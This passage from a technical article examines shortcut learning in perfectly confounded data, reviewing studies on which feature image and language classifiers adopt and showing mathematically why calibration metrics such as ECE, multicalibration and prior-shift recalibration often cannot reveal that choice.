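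In a second data set, UTKFace, which contains photographs of faces, the confounded cues were ethnicity, gender and age. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue dominated. None of the three cues could account for the networks' 100 per cent accuracy on the diagonal images, and Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. Testing a classifier for two candidate concepts may therefore miss the one it uses.

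In another experiment, they trained one ResNet20 to follow colour and another to follow orientation, by giving each the full grid with the matching labels. They then found a continuous path between the two sets of weights along which the in-distribution loss, measured on the diagonal images, stayed close to zero. Networks near one end of the path follow colour and networks near the other end follow orientation, with a single, usually abrupt, switch in between. Someone measuring only the diagonal loss would not detect the switch. Networks along most of the path followed colour, which fits the team's view that colour-based solutions are far more numerous.

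They attribute the preference to simplicity. They estimated how complex each cue is by finding the smallest version of ResNet20 that could memorise its labels with less than 1 per cent error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, the largest size they tried. The networks adopted the cues in the same order.

A network might still contain information it does not use. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested this with images that each combined one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. In one experiment, two of these three features each predicted the label perfectly and the third was irrelevant. After training two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, they froze the weights and trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts a feature from the network's internal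 activations. The probe's accuracy measures how decodable the feature is.

In every case, one of the two predictive features was much more decodable than the other, with colour ahead of shape and shape ahead of texture. The less decodable feature was sometimes harder to decode than in an untrained network. In AlexNet, this happened to shape when it was paired with colour, and to texture when it was paired with shape. Training had therefore removed some, but not all, of the information about a feature that predicted every label correctly. Hermann and Lampinen note that unused features often remain decodable to some extent. They also found that the feature that was more decodable before training remained so afterwards, so an untrained network could be used to forecast, with little compute, which feature training will favour.

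Kina and Petersen's results suggest that a network can rely on a shortcut and still retain useful information. They adjusted a conventionally trained network's outputs as if the disease were equally common in the two shortcut groups. Among patients for whom the shortcut pointed to the wrong diagnosis, AUROC rose from 0.23 to 0.73. An AUROC of 0.23 means that the network usually ranked a healthy patient above a sick one. After the adjustment it usually ranked the sick patient higher, even though the layers that process the image were not retrained. However, their data were not perfectly confounded. This kind of adjustment relies on each shortcut group containing both sick and healthy patients, whereas each language in the code-and-prose data comes with only one label.

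Networks can rely on an easier feature even when a harder one predicts the label better. In a further experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used strings of 32 binary digits instead of images. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard feature, which requires a non-linear calculation. Networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80 per cent of the time and the hard feature matched it 90 per cent of the time. In-distribution accuracy could in principle reveal that choice because it lowers accuracy, but under perfect confounding, relying on the easy feature does not lower accuracy.

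In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues later distinguished how reliably a feature predicts the label from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. When two features were equally reliable, networks relied on the more available one. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of non-linear units introduced it, and additional layers made it stronger. In one test, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class, and a convolutional network relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. This may be one reason image classifiers so often rely on the background, which usually covers more of the picture than the object does.

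Recent work finds similar behaviour when the confounding is strong but not perfect. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) includes a synthetic data set of squares in which two numbers, one causal and one confounding, define each image. The study could therefore generate images across the whole range of both numbers and plot the classifier's confidence at each point. In the version with the stronger correlation, the boundary between the two predicted classes ran almost parallel to the axis of the causal feature, so the prediction depended almost entirely on the confounding feature.

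### Thirty-seven features of text

The largest experiment on perfectly confounded text is the 2026 feature-strength study, which is also the source of the code-and-prose example. It covers 37 binary features, including language, the presence of code, emotional tone, ALL CAPS, a planted nonsense word and whether the text contains a lie. Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 gave a usable grid like the one for code and prose. The study trained on each of these pairs in both directions, for example Spanish code against English prose and English code against Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326 contests. Most of the work used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model.

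Another language model wrote the passages, and a third checked that each passage had the intended features. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics, so a classifier could not infer the label from the topic. The classifiers were built in two main ways. Fine-tuning further trained all the model's weights until it answered with the right label. Probing left the model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its activations, averaged over the passage.

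The measure of which feature a classifier adopted uses only the two cells that were missing from training. It is expressed in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, whose unit is the nat. A value of 0 means even odds, 5 nats corresponds to a probability of 0.993, and 10 nats to 0.99995. Let $\ell$ be the log-odds of the label that fits the language over the label that fits the content. The feature difference for language against code is the average

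$$D=\tfrac12\left[\ell(\text{Spanish prose})+\ell(\text{English code})\right],$$

which is positive if the classifier follows language and negative if it follows content.

The study's main finding is that a single number per feature, its strength $s$, predicts these differences well:

$$D_{AB}\approx s_A-s_B.$$

Like the gap between two chess players' ratings, the gap between two features' strengths should predict the result of a contest that has not yet taken place. To test this, the study fitted the strengths on all pairs except one and then predicted the winner of the missing pair. The predicted winner was correct for 92.4 per cent of pairs under fine-tuning and 96.5 per cent under probing. Predictions based on text length were correct for 53 per cent, barely better than chance, and those based only on which words occur were correct for about 67 per cent. The ranking was also consistent.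 When feature A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in 98.4 per cent of cases under fine-tuning and 99.7 per cent under probing.

Features that affect the whole passage, such as its language or the use of digits in place of letters, were among the strongest. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and the writer calling itself an AI were among the weakest. A developer who trains a lie detector on data where lies coincide with some other feature will therefore probably get a detector of that feature instead. In one contest, lies coincided with emotional language during training. The resulting classifier labelled a calm passage "not emotional" with a confidence of 0.996 (a margin of 5.6 nats), although every sentence in it was false, including a claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides.

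Margins of that size were common. When a classifier clearly followed one feature over the other, the margin was typically 5 to 20 nats for probes and 10 to 30 for fine-tuned models, and even 5 nats corresponds to confidence above 0.99. This supports the deployment arithmetic's assumption that a classifier following the wrong concept can be as certain on conflict inputs as it was in training.

For probes, the study offers a simple explanation of why strengths subtract. Let $a$ be the average change in the model's activations when a passage is Spanish instead of English, and $b$ the change when it is code instead of prose. If the two changes simply add up around a midpoint, Spanish code lies at $+\frac12(a+b)$ and English prose at $-\frac12(a+b)$. A strongly regularised probe then points roughly along the line between them, in the direction $a+b$. Its score for a Spanish article, which lies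 at $\frac12(a-b)$, is

$$(a+b)\cdot\tfrac12(a-b)=\tfrac12\left(|a|^2-|b|^2\right).$$

The probe follows language if language changes the activations (by $a$) more than code does (by $b$). Its score for a Spanish program from the training distribution is $\frac12|a+b|^2$, which stays the same if $a$ and $b$ trade places, so this score doesn't show which concept the probe follows. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, with $|a|^2=9$ and $|b|^2=1$. The probe scores the Spanish program at 5 and a Spanish article at 4, and classifies both as code. If the values are reversed, the program still scores 5, but the article scores $-4$ and is classified as prose.

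The explanation is approximate, and it works less well for fine-tuning. The strengths under the two methods had a rank correlation of only 0.63, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A single planted phrase barely moves the average activation, but a fine-tuned model can still learn it over the competing concept. Strength alone also does not always determine which concept a fine-tuned model learns. The model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones were sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was switched. The study could not establish when such reversals happen.

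Fine-tuned models responded more than probes to changes in how obvious a feature was. Making the losing feature more intense, for instance by turning every sentence into a blatant lie, moved fine-tuned models towards it by about 3.7 nats on average. This changed the winner in 58 per cent of near ties but not in decisive contests. Probes moved by about 0.22 nats, and the winner changed in only one of the 663 probe contests.

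When two features were almost equally strong, the model often learned neither during fine-tuning. In about 40 per cent of these runs, it gave the same answer to almost every input. In-distribution accuracy would reveal this, because a constant answer is right only half the time on balanced classes. Retraining on the same data also sometimes changed which feature the model learned.

In a check on 100 pairs, the probe ranking carried over to four other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, with rank correlations of at least 0.98. For fine-tuning, the correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Fine-tuning a newer model with 27 billion parameters made the safety-relevant features stronger, especially harmfulness, although the rest remained weak. Naming the intended concept in the prompt also helped fine-tuned models.

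The study also broke the confounding by adding one of the missing cells to the training data, with labels that followed the weaker feature. With this addition, the classifier handled the last unseen cell correctly in 69 per cent of cases. The method failed systematically when the gap in strength between the two features exceeded about 12.7 nats, mostly for safety behaviours such as lying.

An automated research system ran much of the study. The human author designed the experiments and wrote the report, but nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author rates the project as slightly less rigorous than a mid-programme update from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but puts the chance that the overall story is right at about 80 per cent. The main worry is the generated passages, since the author checked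 only samples of them. Results agreed across models and methods, which makes a simple coding error a less likely explanation for the general pattern, but many of those checks reused the same kind of generated text.

The study does not report accuracy or calibration on fresh passages from the two training cells, so it is strong evidence about which concept networks adopt but does not test whether in-distribution scores hide the choice. Other work provides some evidence on accuracy, but not on calibration. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares ordinary concept probes with deliberately misaligned ones, trained to detect features that accompany a concept without being necessary for it. It concludes that ordinary probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on such features. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*,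 Singh (2026) likewise writes that shortcuts in language models often produce high in-distribution accuracy but fail when the data change.

### Does lower calibration error go with more shortcut use?

In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz report that language models with lower ECE tend to rely more on shortcuts. This claim goes further than the equivalence proof, because it would make good calibration a warning sign.

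They fine-tuned five language models that are small by current standards (BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ALBERT and BART) on eight classification tasks and averaged each result over five runs. To count shortcuts, they estimated which three words contributed most to each prediction and ranked all the words in the data by how strongly they were associated with each label. They counted a prediction as shortcut-cued if its most influential words were among the top 5 per cent for the predicted label.

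The table below shows their results averaged over the five models. The models classify sentences as grammatical or not in CoLA, film reviews as positive or not in SST-2, questions by the kind of answer they need in TREC, and news stories by topic in AG News. The other tasks use tweets.

| Task | Type | Shortcut-cued predictions | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | two classes | 57% | 0.17 |
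| Hate | two classes | 94% | 0.42 |
| Irony | two classes | 79% | 0.25 |
| SST-2 | two classes | 85% | 0.45 |
| AG News | several classes | 95% | 0.01 |
| Emotion | several classes | 74% | 0.07 |
| Sentiment | several classes | 78% | 0.05 |
| TREC | several classes | 92% | 0.12 |

If models with lower ECE used more shortcuts, ECE would be negatively correlated with the share of shortcut-cued predictions. Over all 40 combinations of model and task, the correlation is 0.14. Within tasks, the direction varies. Models with more shortcut-cued predictions had a lower ECE on CoLA, SST-2 and Sentiment, and a higher one on Hate, Irony, Emotion and TREC. On AG News every model had the same ECE. The paper also uses the ratio of task score to shortcut share. If the claim held, this ratio would be positively correlated with ECE, but the correlation is about −0.09.

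The comparison between models does not support the claim either. Bihani and Rayz describe BERT and RoBERTa as better calibrated and more reliant on shortcuts than DeBERTa and BART. Averaged over the eight tasks, however, DeBERTa had more shortcut-cued predictions than RoBERTa, 83 against 80 per cent.

The clearest counterexample is BERT on TREC, which had the highest share of shortcut-cued predictions in the study, 97.4 per cent, and an ECE of 0.39, the worst of any model on a task with several classes. Among the 20 combinations with several classes, the correlation is 0.04 with this result and −0.58 without it. If there were a reason to exclude it, the remaining results would give the claim some support, though much of that would come from AG News, a task with many shortcut-cued predictions and very few errors.

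The figures for two-class tasks also look odd. DeBERTa scored about 95 per cent on SST-2 but had an ECE of 0.47. Confidence in the predicted class is at least 0.5 when there are two classes, so this ECE is possible only if the model's confidence was close to 0.5 for almost all its predictions, which would be strange for a fine-tuned model. The calculation may have used the probability of the positive class instead of the probability of the predicted class. A correct negative prediction with a 0.02 probability of "positive" would then count as a gap of 0.98, and on balanced data the ECE would approach 0.5 however well the model did. If so, the ECEs for the two groups of tasks are not comparable.

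The shortcut measure is also flawed because it counts legitimate cues. In one of the paper's examples, the review "This is awesome!", it treats "awesome" as a shortcut to the verdict "positive". Bihani and Rayz acknowledge that some of the words, such as "President" in world news, can be genuine cues, but argue that the models rely on them too heavily. A high share of shortcut-cued predictions may therefore mean only that the right answer depends on a few telling words.

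The cues were also not perfectly confounded with the labels. In some ordinary test examples, a cue suggested the wrong label, and the models misclassified some of these. One model classified a story about diplomacy with "oil-rich Venezuela" as business news. Such errors lower in-distribution accuracy and can raise the ECE, so the study could in principle have found a link between calibration and shortcut use that would be impossible under perfect confounding.

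The data do support the weaker conclusion that a low ECE is compatible with heavy use of cue words. All five models had an ECE of 0.01 on AG News, and 92 to 97 per cent of their predictions were shortcut-cued. DeBERTa also scored similarly on AG News and TREC, with ECEs of 0.01 and 0.03 and task scores of 95 and 94 per cent. But it relied mainly on content words for the AG News stories and more on function words and punctuation for the TREC questions.

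## What changes when the concepts disagree on a few training inputs?

Most data sets that researchers use to study spurious concepts are not perfectly confounded. *Waterbirds*, a standard benchmark, asks a network to tell land birds from water birds in composite photographs. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports that 73 per cent of its training images show land birds over land and 22 per cent show water birds over water. The two mismatched combinations make up 4 and 1 per cent, so the two concepts disagree on one image in twenty. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blonde hair and gender is the spurious concept, blonde men make up 1 per cent of the training images.

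When the concepts disagree on a few training inputs, held-out data from the same source contain evidence about which concept the classifier adopted, but the few inputs on which the concepts disagree barely change an overall score.

### How far apart can the scores be?

Let $e$ be the fraction of in-distribution inputs that are conflict inputs. As before, one classifier follows code, the other follows language, and both use the same confidence map. They assign the same probability to every passage outside the conflict set $C$, so any difference in their scores comes from $C$.

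For ECE, it helps to use a form that *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) gives, which sums the bias at each stated probability $v$:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_v\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(v-Y)\,\mathbf 1\{p(X)=v\}\bigr]\Bigr|.$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For each $v$, split the expectation into a part $a(v)$ from the passages where the concepts agree and a part from the conflict inputs. The first part is the same for both classifiers. Call the second part $b_g(v)$ for the code-based classifier and $b_h(v)$ for the language-based one. Then

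$$\bigl|\mathrm{ECE}_g-\mathrm{ECE}_h\bigr|\;\le\;\sum_v\bigl|b_g(v)-b_h(v)\bigr|\;\le\;\sum_v|b_g(v)|+\sum_v|b_h(v)|\;\le\;2e.$$

The last step holds because a predicted probability differs from the label by at most 1, so each classifier's conflict inputs contribute at most $e$. Binning the predictions by probability or by confidence does not affect the argument.

For a symmetric map such as 0.99/0.01, the bound tightens to $e$, because on a conflict input one classifier outputs 0.99 and the other 0.01, so their distances from the label add up to 1.

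The two classifiers' Brier scores differ by at most $e$, because each passage contributes a squared error between 0 and 1 and these errors differ only on the conflict inputs.

Log loss has no such bound. Suppose that both classifiers have confidence $c$ and the label of a conflict input is correct. The code-based classifier's loss on it is $-\ln c$ and the language-based one's is $-\ln(1-c)$, which makes the overall difference

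$$\mathrm{LogLoss}_h-\mathrm{LogLoss}_g=e\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The logarithm is the confidence in log-odds, the unit the feature-strength study used for its margins. It is 4.6 nats at a confidence of 0.99 and grows without limit as $c$ approaches 1. If a classifier assigns a probability of exactly 0 to the true label of even one conflict input, its log loss is infinite.

### A wrong classifier with the better calibration score

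In this example, $e=0.001$, the confidence is 0.99, and the labels contain no errors. Half the passages are code, and the conflict inputs are split evenly between English programs and Spanish prose.

| | Code-based | Language-based |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 99.9% |
| ECE | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Brier score | 0.00010 | 0.00108 |
| Log loss | 0.0101 | 0.0146 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy on the conflict inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 |

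The language-based classifier has the lower ECE because, as in the deployment example, its few mistakes bring its accuracy closer to its confidence. On the conflict inputs alone, it is wrong every time with a confidence of 0.99.

In general, the wrong classifier has the lower ECE whenever $0<e<2(1-c)$. This range narrows as confidence rises, and at a confidence of 0.9999 it covers only values of $e$ below 0.0002. Higher confidence still does not make ECE a reliable guide, because training with log loss tends to give either classifier a near-zero ECE. Log loss is a proper score, so a classifier that used only language would minimise it by setting its confidence to the true frequency, here 0.999, where its ECE is zero.

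The Brier score does rank the two correctly, and the decomposition from Perez-Lebel and colleagues shows why. The language-based classifier has a calibration loss of $(0.999-0.99)^2=0.000081$ and a grouping loss of $0.999\times0.001=0.000999$, for the total of 0.00108 in the table. The code-based classifier has a calibration loss of 0.0001 and no grouping loss. The wrong classifier does better only on calibration, which is the only component ECE measures.

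Perez-Lebel and colleagues also point out that a proper score alone does not show whether a classifier is good enough, because it combines the classifier's faults with the randomness of the labels. This matters here because a team usually has one classifier and no correct one to compare it with. Suppose the team's classifier follows code, but one label in a thousand is wrong, regardless of the passage. It has an accuracy of 99.9 per cent, an ECE of 0.009, a Brier score of 0.00108 and a log loss of 0.0146, the same figures as the language-based classifier with correct labels. To tell the cases apart, someone has to read the ten or so mistakes in a test set of 10,000. If the labels are wrong, the mistakes will be mislabelled passages of every kind. If the classifier follows language, they will all be English programs and Spanish prose.

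Choosing among classifiers by their overall validation score has the same weakness. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tuned its networks by accuracy on validation data that contained the spurious correlation. The networks it selected relied heavily on the confounder and did poorly on the minority groups. The effect was strongest where the correlation was closer to perfect and two of the four groups were rare, and where the confounder was a simple feature, such as the opacity of a watermark. The study therefore also reports worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious concept that the classifier handles worst. In the example above, worst-group accuracy is 100 per cent for the code-based classifier and zero for the language-based one.

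### How many inputs does it take to find a conflict?

The earlier calculation for one conflict input in a thousand works for any $e$: a random sample of $n$ passages contains none with probability $(1-e)^n\approx\exp(-en)$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$n\approx\frac{\ln 20}{e}\approx\frac{3}{e},$$

so a team needs about 3,000 passages to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one when $e=0.001$. English programs alone are half as common as conflict inputs in general, and finding one of those takes about 6,000.

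Drug-safety specialists use the same calculation in reverse and call it the "rule of 3". If none of the $n$ patients in a trial has a given side effect, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate is $3/n$. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule and notes that it also applies within subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. For the classifier, 3,000 passages without a conflict input would support the claim that $e$ is below about 0.001. They could not establish that the concepts are perfectly confounded, and a service that classified a million similar passages a day might still receive a thousand conflict inputs among them.

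One conflict input is enough to identify the concept only if the classifier follows exactly one of two known concepts. Trained networks often respond to several cues at once, so a team would want to know how often the classifier follows each concept. Estimating that proportion to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 conflict inputs. Collecting them would take about 100,000 random passages at $e=0.001$, or 2,000 images at the 5 per cent conflict rate in the Waterbirds training set.

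These numbers also hold only if someone recognises the conflict inputs. If the labels are correct, the team can find these inputs by looking for passages whose language and label don't match, but it must first think to check language.

### Calibration within groups

Since averaging hides the failure, an obvious response is to check calibration separately in different groups of inputs. A classifier is calibrated by groups if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies within each group $G$:

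$$\Pr(Y=1\mid X\in G,\;p(X)=q)=q\quad\text{for every group } G \text{ and every } q \text{ stated in it.}$$

Comparing calibration on Spanish and English passages would not reveal that a classifier relies on language. Suppose 75 per cent of the Spanish passages are code, against 25 per cent of the English ones. A classifier that ignores content and assigns every Spanish passage a 0.75 probability of being code, and every English passage 0.25, is perfectly calibrated in both groups. Its failure appears only when a team also separates code from prose within each language, because Spanish prose gets a 0.75 probability of being code although none of it is.

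Within a single cell of the grid, though, calibration reveals little that accuracy would not. Every correctly labelled passage of Spanish prose has the label 0, so a classifier is calibrated there if it assigns these passages probabilities near zero.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, the subgroup standard mentioned earlier, out of concern about discrimination. If a lender's algorithm gave every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan, it would be calibrated for the community as a whole but unfair to the members who were sure to repay. Multicalibration can cover a great many sets of inputs, which may overlap, such as every group defined by a combination of up to four attributes or every group that a small decision tree can pick out.

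If the collection includes "English and contains code", a language-based classifier fails the requirement. The learning algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues would also correct the classifier, since it repeatedly searches for a set where the predictions are off and shifts them towards the observed frequency. They prove that this barely reduces accuracy.

The conflict inputs must, however, form their own set or a large enough part of one, because the definition has a tolerance $\alpha$. For all but a fraction $\alpha$ of each set, the passages that receive a given probability must have an average true probability within $\alpha$ of it. With $\alpha=0.01$, the language-based classifier from the table passes on the sets of all passages, all code, all prose, all Spanish text and all English text. English programs, for example, make up only 0.1 per cent of all code, and the definition allows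 the classifier to be wrong about 1 per cent. It fails only on sets where conflict inputs are concentrated.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues place two conditions on the sets, and both cause difficulty here. Each set must contain at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the population, and a program must be able to determine from an individual's data whether that individual belongs to the set.

The first is sample size. The number of labelled examples their method needs grows in proportion to $1/\gamma^{3/2}$, so reducing the smallest group from 10 per cent of the data to 0.1 per cent multiplies the requirement by 1,000. Later work often weights a group's calibration error by the group's size. Conflict inputs that make up 0.1 per cent of the data then have a weighted error of at most 0.001, even if the classifier is certain and wrong about all of them. A classifier can therefore meet a multicalibration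 error target of $\varepsilon=0.01$ however badly calibrated it is on that group.

A calibration target strict enough to matter takes much more data to meet. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that the number of examples needed to learn a multicalibrated predictor grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$ when the number of groups may grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for ordinary calibration. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is a billion examples instead of a million. With a short, fixed list of groups, the rate returns to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Auditing an existing classifier on one named group takes far fewer examples than learning either kind of predictor, as the 3,000 passages show, so knowing which group to examine greatly reduces the data needed.

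The second condition, that a program can recognise members of the group, is harder to meet. A program that picks out English programs must detect code, which is the job the team wanted the classifier to do. A team with a reliable code detector would not need the classifier, so in practice it would have to rely on human labels or an imperfect detector.

Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, worked out how much an imperfect detector can establish. They had in mind sensitive attributes such as race, which medical data often omit for legal reasons. Let $\hat G$ be the group that the detector picks out in place of the true group $G$, and let $\mathrm{err}$ be the share of all inputs that it puts on the wrong side. For a classifier $f$ with mean squared error $\mathrm{MSE}(f)$, which is the Brier score, they prove that

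$$\mathrm{ECE}(f,G)\;\le\;\mathrm{ECE}(f,\hat G)+\min\Bigl(\mathrm{err},\,\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}(f)\cdot\mathrm{err}}\Bigr),$$

where both calibration errors carry the size weighting.

This guarantee is weak for a rare group. If conflict inputs make up 0.1 per cent of the data, a "detector" that never flags anything has an error rate of only 0.001, so the language-based classifier's weighted error on those inputs is at most 0.001. The actual figure is 0.00099, but the bound would also hold if the classifier were wrong about every conflict input. To guarantee an average gap of at most 0.1 among the conflict inputs, the weighted bound would have to be 0.0001 or less. For the code-based classifier in the table, this would require a detector that errs on fewer than one passage in 10,000.

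Clustering may help when nobody has named the spurious concept. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses maps of how much each region of an image contributes to the classifier's output. It separates the contributions that align with a shortcut from those that align with the task, then groups the maps by recurring patterns. On five data sets, including Waterbirds, CelebA and a collection of chest X-rays, the resulting groups of images had different error rates, so an auditor could begin with the group that had the highest. Error rates can differ only if the classifier makes some errors, and it may make none on perfectly confounded images.

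### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Kina and Petersen's adjustment of disease classifiers, discussed in the previous section, is the most direct attempt to treat shortcut reliance as a calibration problem. Their classifiers detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, so a visible drain suggests that the patient has already been diagnosed. A classifier that relies on the drain is of little use for undiagnosed patients.

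Kina and Petersen built training and validation sets in which 75 per cent of patients with pneumothorax had a drain and 75 per cent of those without it had none. A quarter of the cases were therefore conflict inputs, far more than in the earlier examples. They tested the classifiers separately on aligned cases, where drain and disease are both present or both absent, and on misaligned ones.

DenseNet-121, a standard image network, had an AUROC of 0.995 on the aligned cases and 0.226 on the misaligned ones, averaged over ten training runs. If it had relied only on drains, the AUROCs would have been 1 and 0, because every misaligned comparison pairs a sick patient without a drain with a healthy patient who has one. The network still depended mostly on the drain, even though conflict inputs made up 25 per cent of the training data.

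Kina and Petersen attribute this to the way ordinary training calibrates predictions for each group to that group's prevalence (the share of its patients who have the disease), as described in the previous section. When they tested one of their classifiers on balanced data, it was overconfident about patients with drains and underconfident about those without. This is consistent with calibration on the training distribution, where patients with drains were more likely to be ill.

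Their remedy is to recalibrate both groups to the same prevalence. If $r$ is the stated probability, $\pi$ the prevalence in the patient's group and $\pi^*$ the common reference value, the corrected probability is

$$f(r)=\frac{\dfrac{\pi^*}{\pi}\,r}{\dfrac{\pi^*}{\pi}\,r+\dfrac{1-\pi^*}{1-\pi}\,(1-r)}.$$

With $\pi^*=0.5$, this multiplies the odds $r/(1-r)$ by $(1-\pi)/\pi$. Suppose the prevalence is 0.75 among patients with drains and 0.25 among the rest. A healthy patient with a drain and a stated probability of 0.6 has odds of 1.5, which fall to 0.5, so the corrected probability is 0.33. For a sick patient with no drain, a stated probability of 0.4 rises to 0.67. The correction moves the sick patient above the healthy one but doesn't change the order within each group.

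Recalibration raised the network's AUROC on misaligned cases to the 0.73 already reported and lowered its AUROC on aligned cases to about the same value. A classifier that had used only the drain would have scored 0.5, because the correction would have left it with the same probability for every case. After recalibration, two larger pretrained models did better on misaligned cases than on aligned ones (0.87 against 0.76 for one of them), which suggests that the correction can overshoot. The test split for this data set contained only 100 images, so small differences between methods mean little.

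The method applies different corrections to patients with and without drains, so using it requires knowing which group each new patient is in. Kina and Petersen didn't have this information for most of their images, so they trained a second network to detect drains. They kept only the images with scores in the top and bottom tenths, where the network was most certain, but a hospital could not discard the uncertain ones.

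The adjustment also needs both classes in every group, so the formula breaks down under perfect confounding. In the original code-and-prose data, $\pi=1$ for Spanish text, which makes the denominator of $(1-\pi^*)/(1-\pi)$ zero, and $\pi=0$ for English text, which makes the other ratio fail. In their experiments, Kina and Petersen fitted the correction on validation data and weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency, which would mean dividing by zero for the missing class. They also propose a training penalty that compares the average scores of sick patients with and without drains, and likewise for healthy patients. The penalty applies only when a training batch contains both groups, which never happens with perfectly confounded data, so training would proceed as if there were no penalty.

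The zeros reflect missing information. The formula comes from *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, who wanted to correct classifiers trained on, say, equal numbers of sick and healthy people before using them on the general population. They derived it from Bayes' rule by assuming that sick people look the same in both settings, that healthy people do too, and that only the proportions change. For Spanish text, this would mean assuming that Spanish prose looks the same after deployment as it did in training, but the training data contain no Spanish prose.

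Replacing $\pi$ with a number slightly below 1 makes the formula computable, but the answer then depends on the number chosen. For a Spanish passage with a stated probability of 0.99, entering a prevalence of 0.9 gives a corrected probability of code of 0.92, entering 0.99 gives 0.50, and entering 0.999 gives 0.09. The data provide no reason to prefer any of these prevalences, although a second data source with a different mix of passages might, as the next section discusses.

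## Can calibration across several data sources reveal the choice?

Calibration is more informative when the data come from several sources. Suppose a classifier gives patients at two hospitals a 0.9 probability of being ill, and 85 per cent of them are ill at one hospital and 95 per cent at the other. If the hospitals contribute equal numbers of these patients, the classifier looks perfectly calibrated on the pooled data. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) use this example in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*. They treat the difference between the hospitals as a reason to suspect that the classifier relies on a feature whose link to illness is unstable, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays. They propose checking calibration in each source separately. Their proposal is the strongest case for using calibration to find out which concept a classifier adopted.

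Each source is called a domain, $E$. A classifier is calibrated on several domains if its stated probabilities are right in every one. This is group calibration with the domains as the groups. The evaluator has to know the source of each test input but doesn't have to suspect language, chest drains or any other spurious concept in advance.

### Calibration and invariance

The argument for this check depends on a lemma about invariance. Wald and colleagues call a classifier invariant if, for each probability it outputs, the frequency of positive labels is the same in every domain, even if that frequency differs from the probability. For example, a classifier that outputs 0.9 for a group of patients is invariant but overconfident if 80 per cent of the group are ill at each hospital.

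Lemma 1 connects calibration and invariance. If a classifier is calibrated on all the domains, the frequency of positive labels matches each stated probability in every domain, so the classifier is invariant. Conversely, recalibration turns an invariant classifier into a calibrated one, here by replacing 0.9 with 0.8. The same replacement works for all the domains because the frequencies are the same in each. Recalibration doesn't raise the squared error in any domain, since the observed frequency is the best single prediction for a group of inputs.

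Wald and colleagues say that a classifier's output contains a spurious correlation if the output's relation to the label changes with the domain. The lemma supports a conclusion about spurious features only under this definition. A concept that the designers did not intend can have the same relation to the label in every domain, so passing the check shows that a classifier has avoided unstable features but does not show that it uses the intended one.

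A classifier that is calibrated on every domain may also use no feature at all, because a constant forecast can be calibrated on all of them if illness is equally common in each. Wald and colleagues therefore combine the calibration check with an accuracy requirement.

### Why the spurious weights must be zero

Their Theorem 1 gives conditions under which the check is conclusive. It concerns linear classifiers, which convert a weighted sum of the features into a probability. It assumes that the label is positive equally often in every domain and that the features follow Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions given the label. For the stable features, these distributions are the same in every domain. For the $d_{\mathrm{sp}}$ spurious features, the means and covariances vary between domains. If there are more than $2d_{\mathrm{sp}}$ domains and they lie in general position, a linear classifier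 that is calibrated on all of them gives every spurious feature a weight of zero.

To see why, write the label as $+1$ or $-1$ and let $s$ be the weighted sum of an input's features. In domain $i$, $s$ averages $m_i$ for positive cases and $-m_i$ for negative ones, with variance $v_i$ in both. If a share $\eta$ of labels is positive, Bayes' rule gives the true log-odds of a positive label as

$$\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}+\frac{2m_i}{v_i}\,s.$$

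The classifier assigns the same probability to a given $s$ in every domain, so it can be calibrated on all of them only if $m_i/v_i$ is the same in each. If the spurious weights are zero, $m_i$ and $v_i$ are the same in every domain and the condition holds. A nonzero spurious weight makes them depend on the domain, so each domain adds an equation that the same weights must satisfy. With enough sufficiently different domains, no nonzero spurious weights satisfy all the equations.

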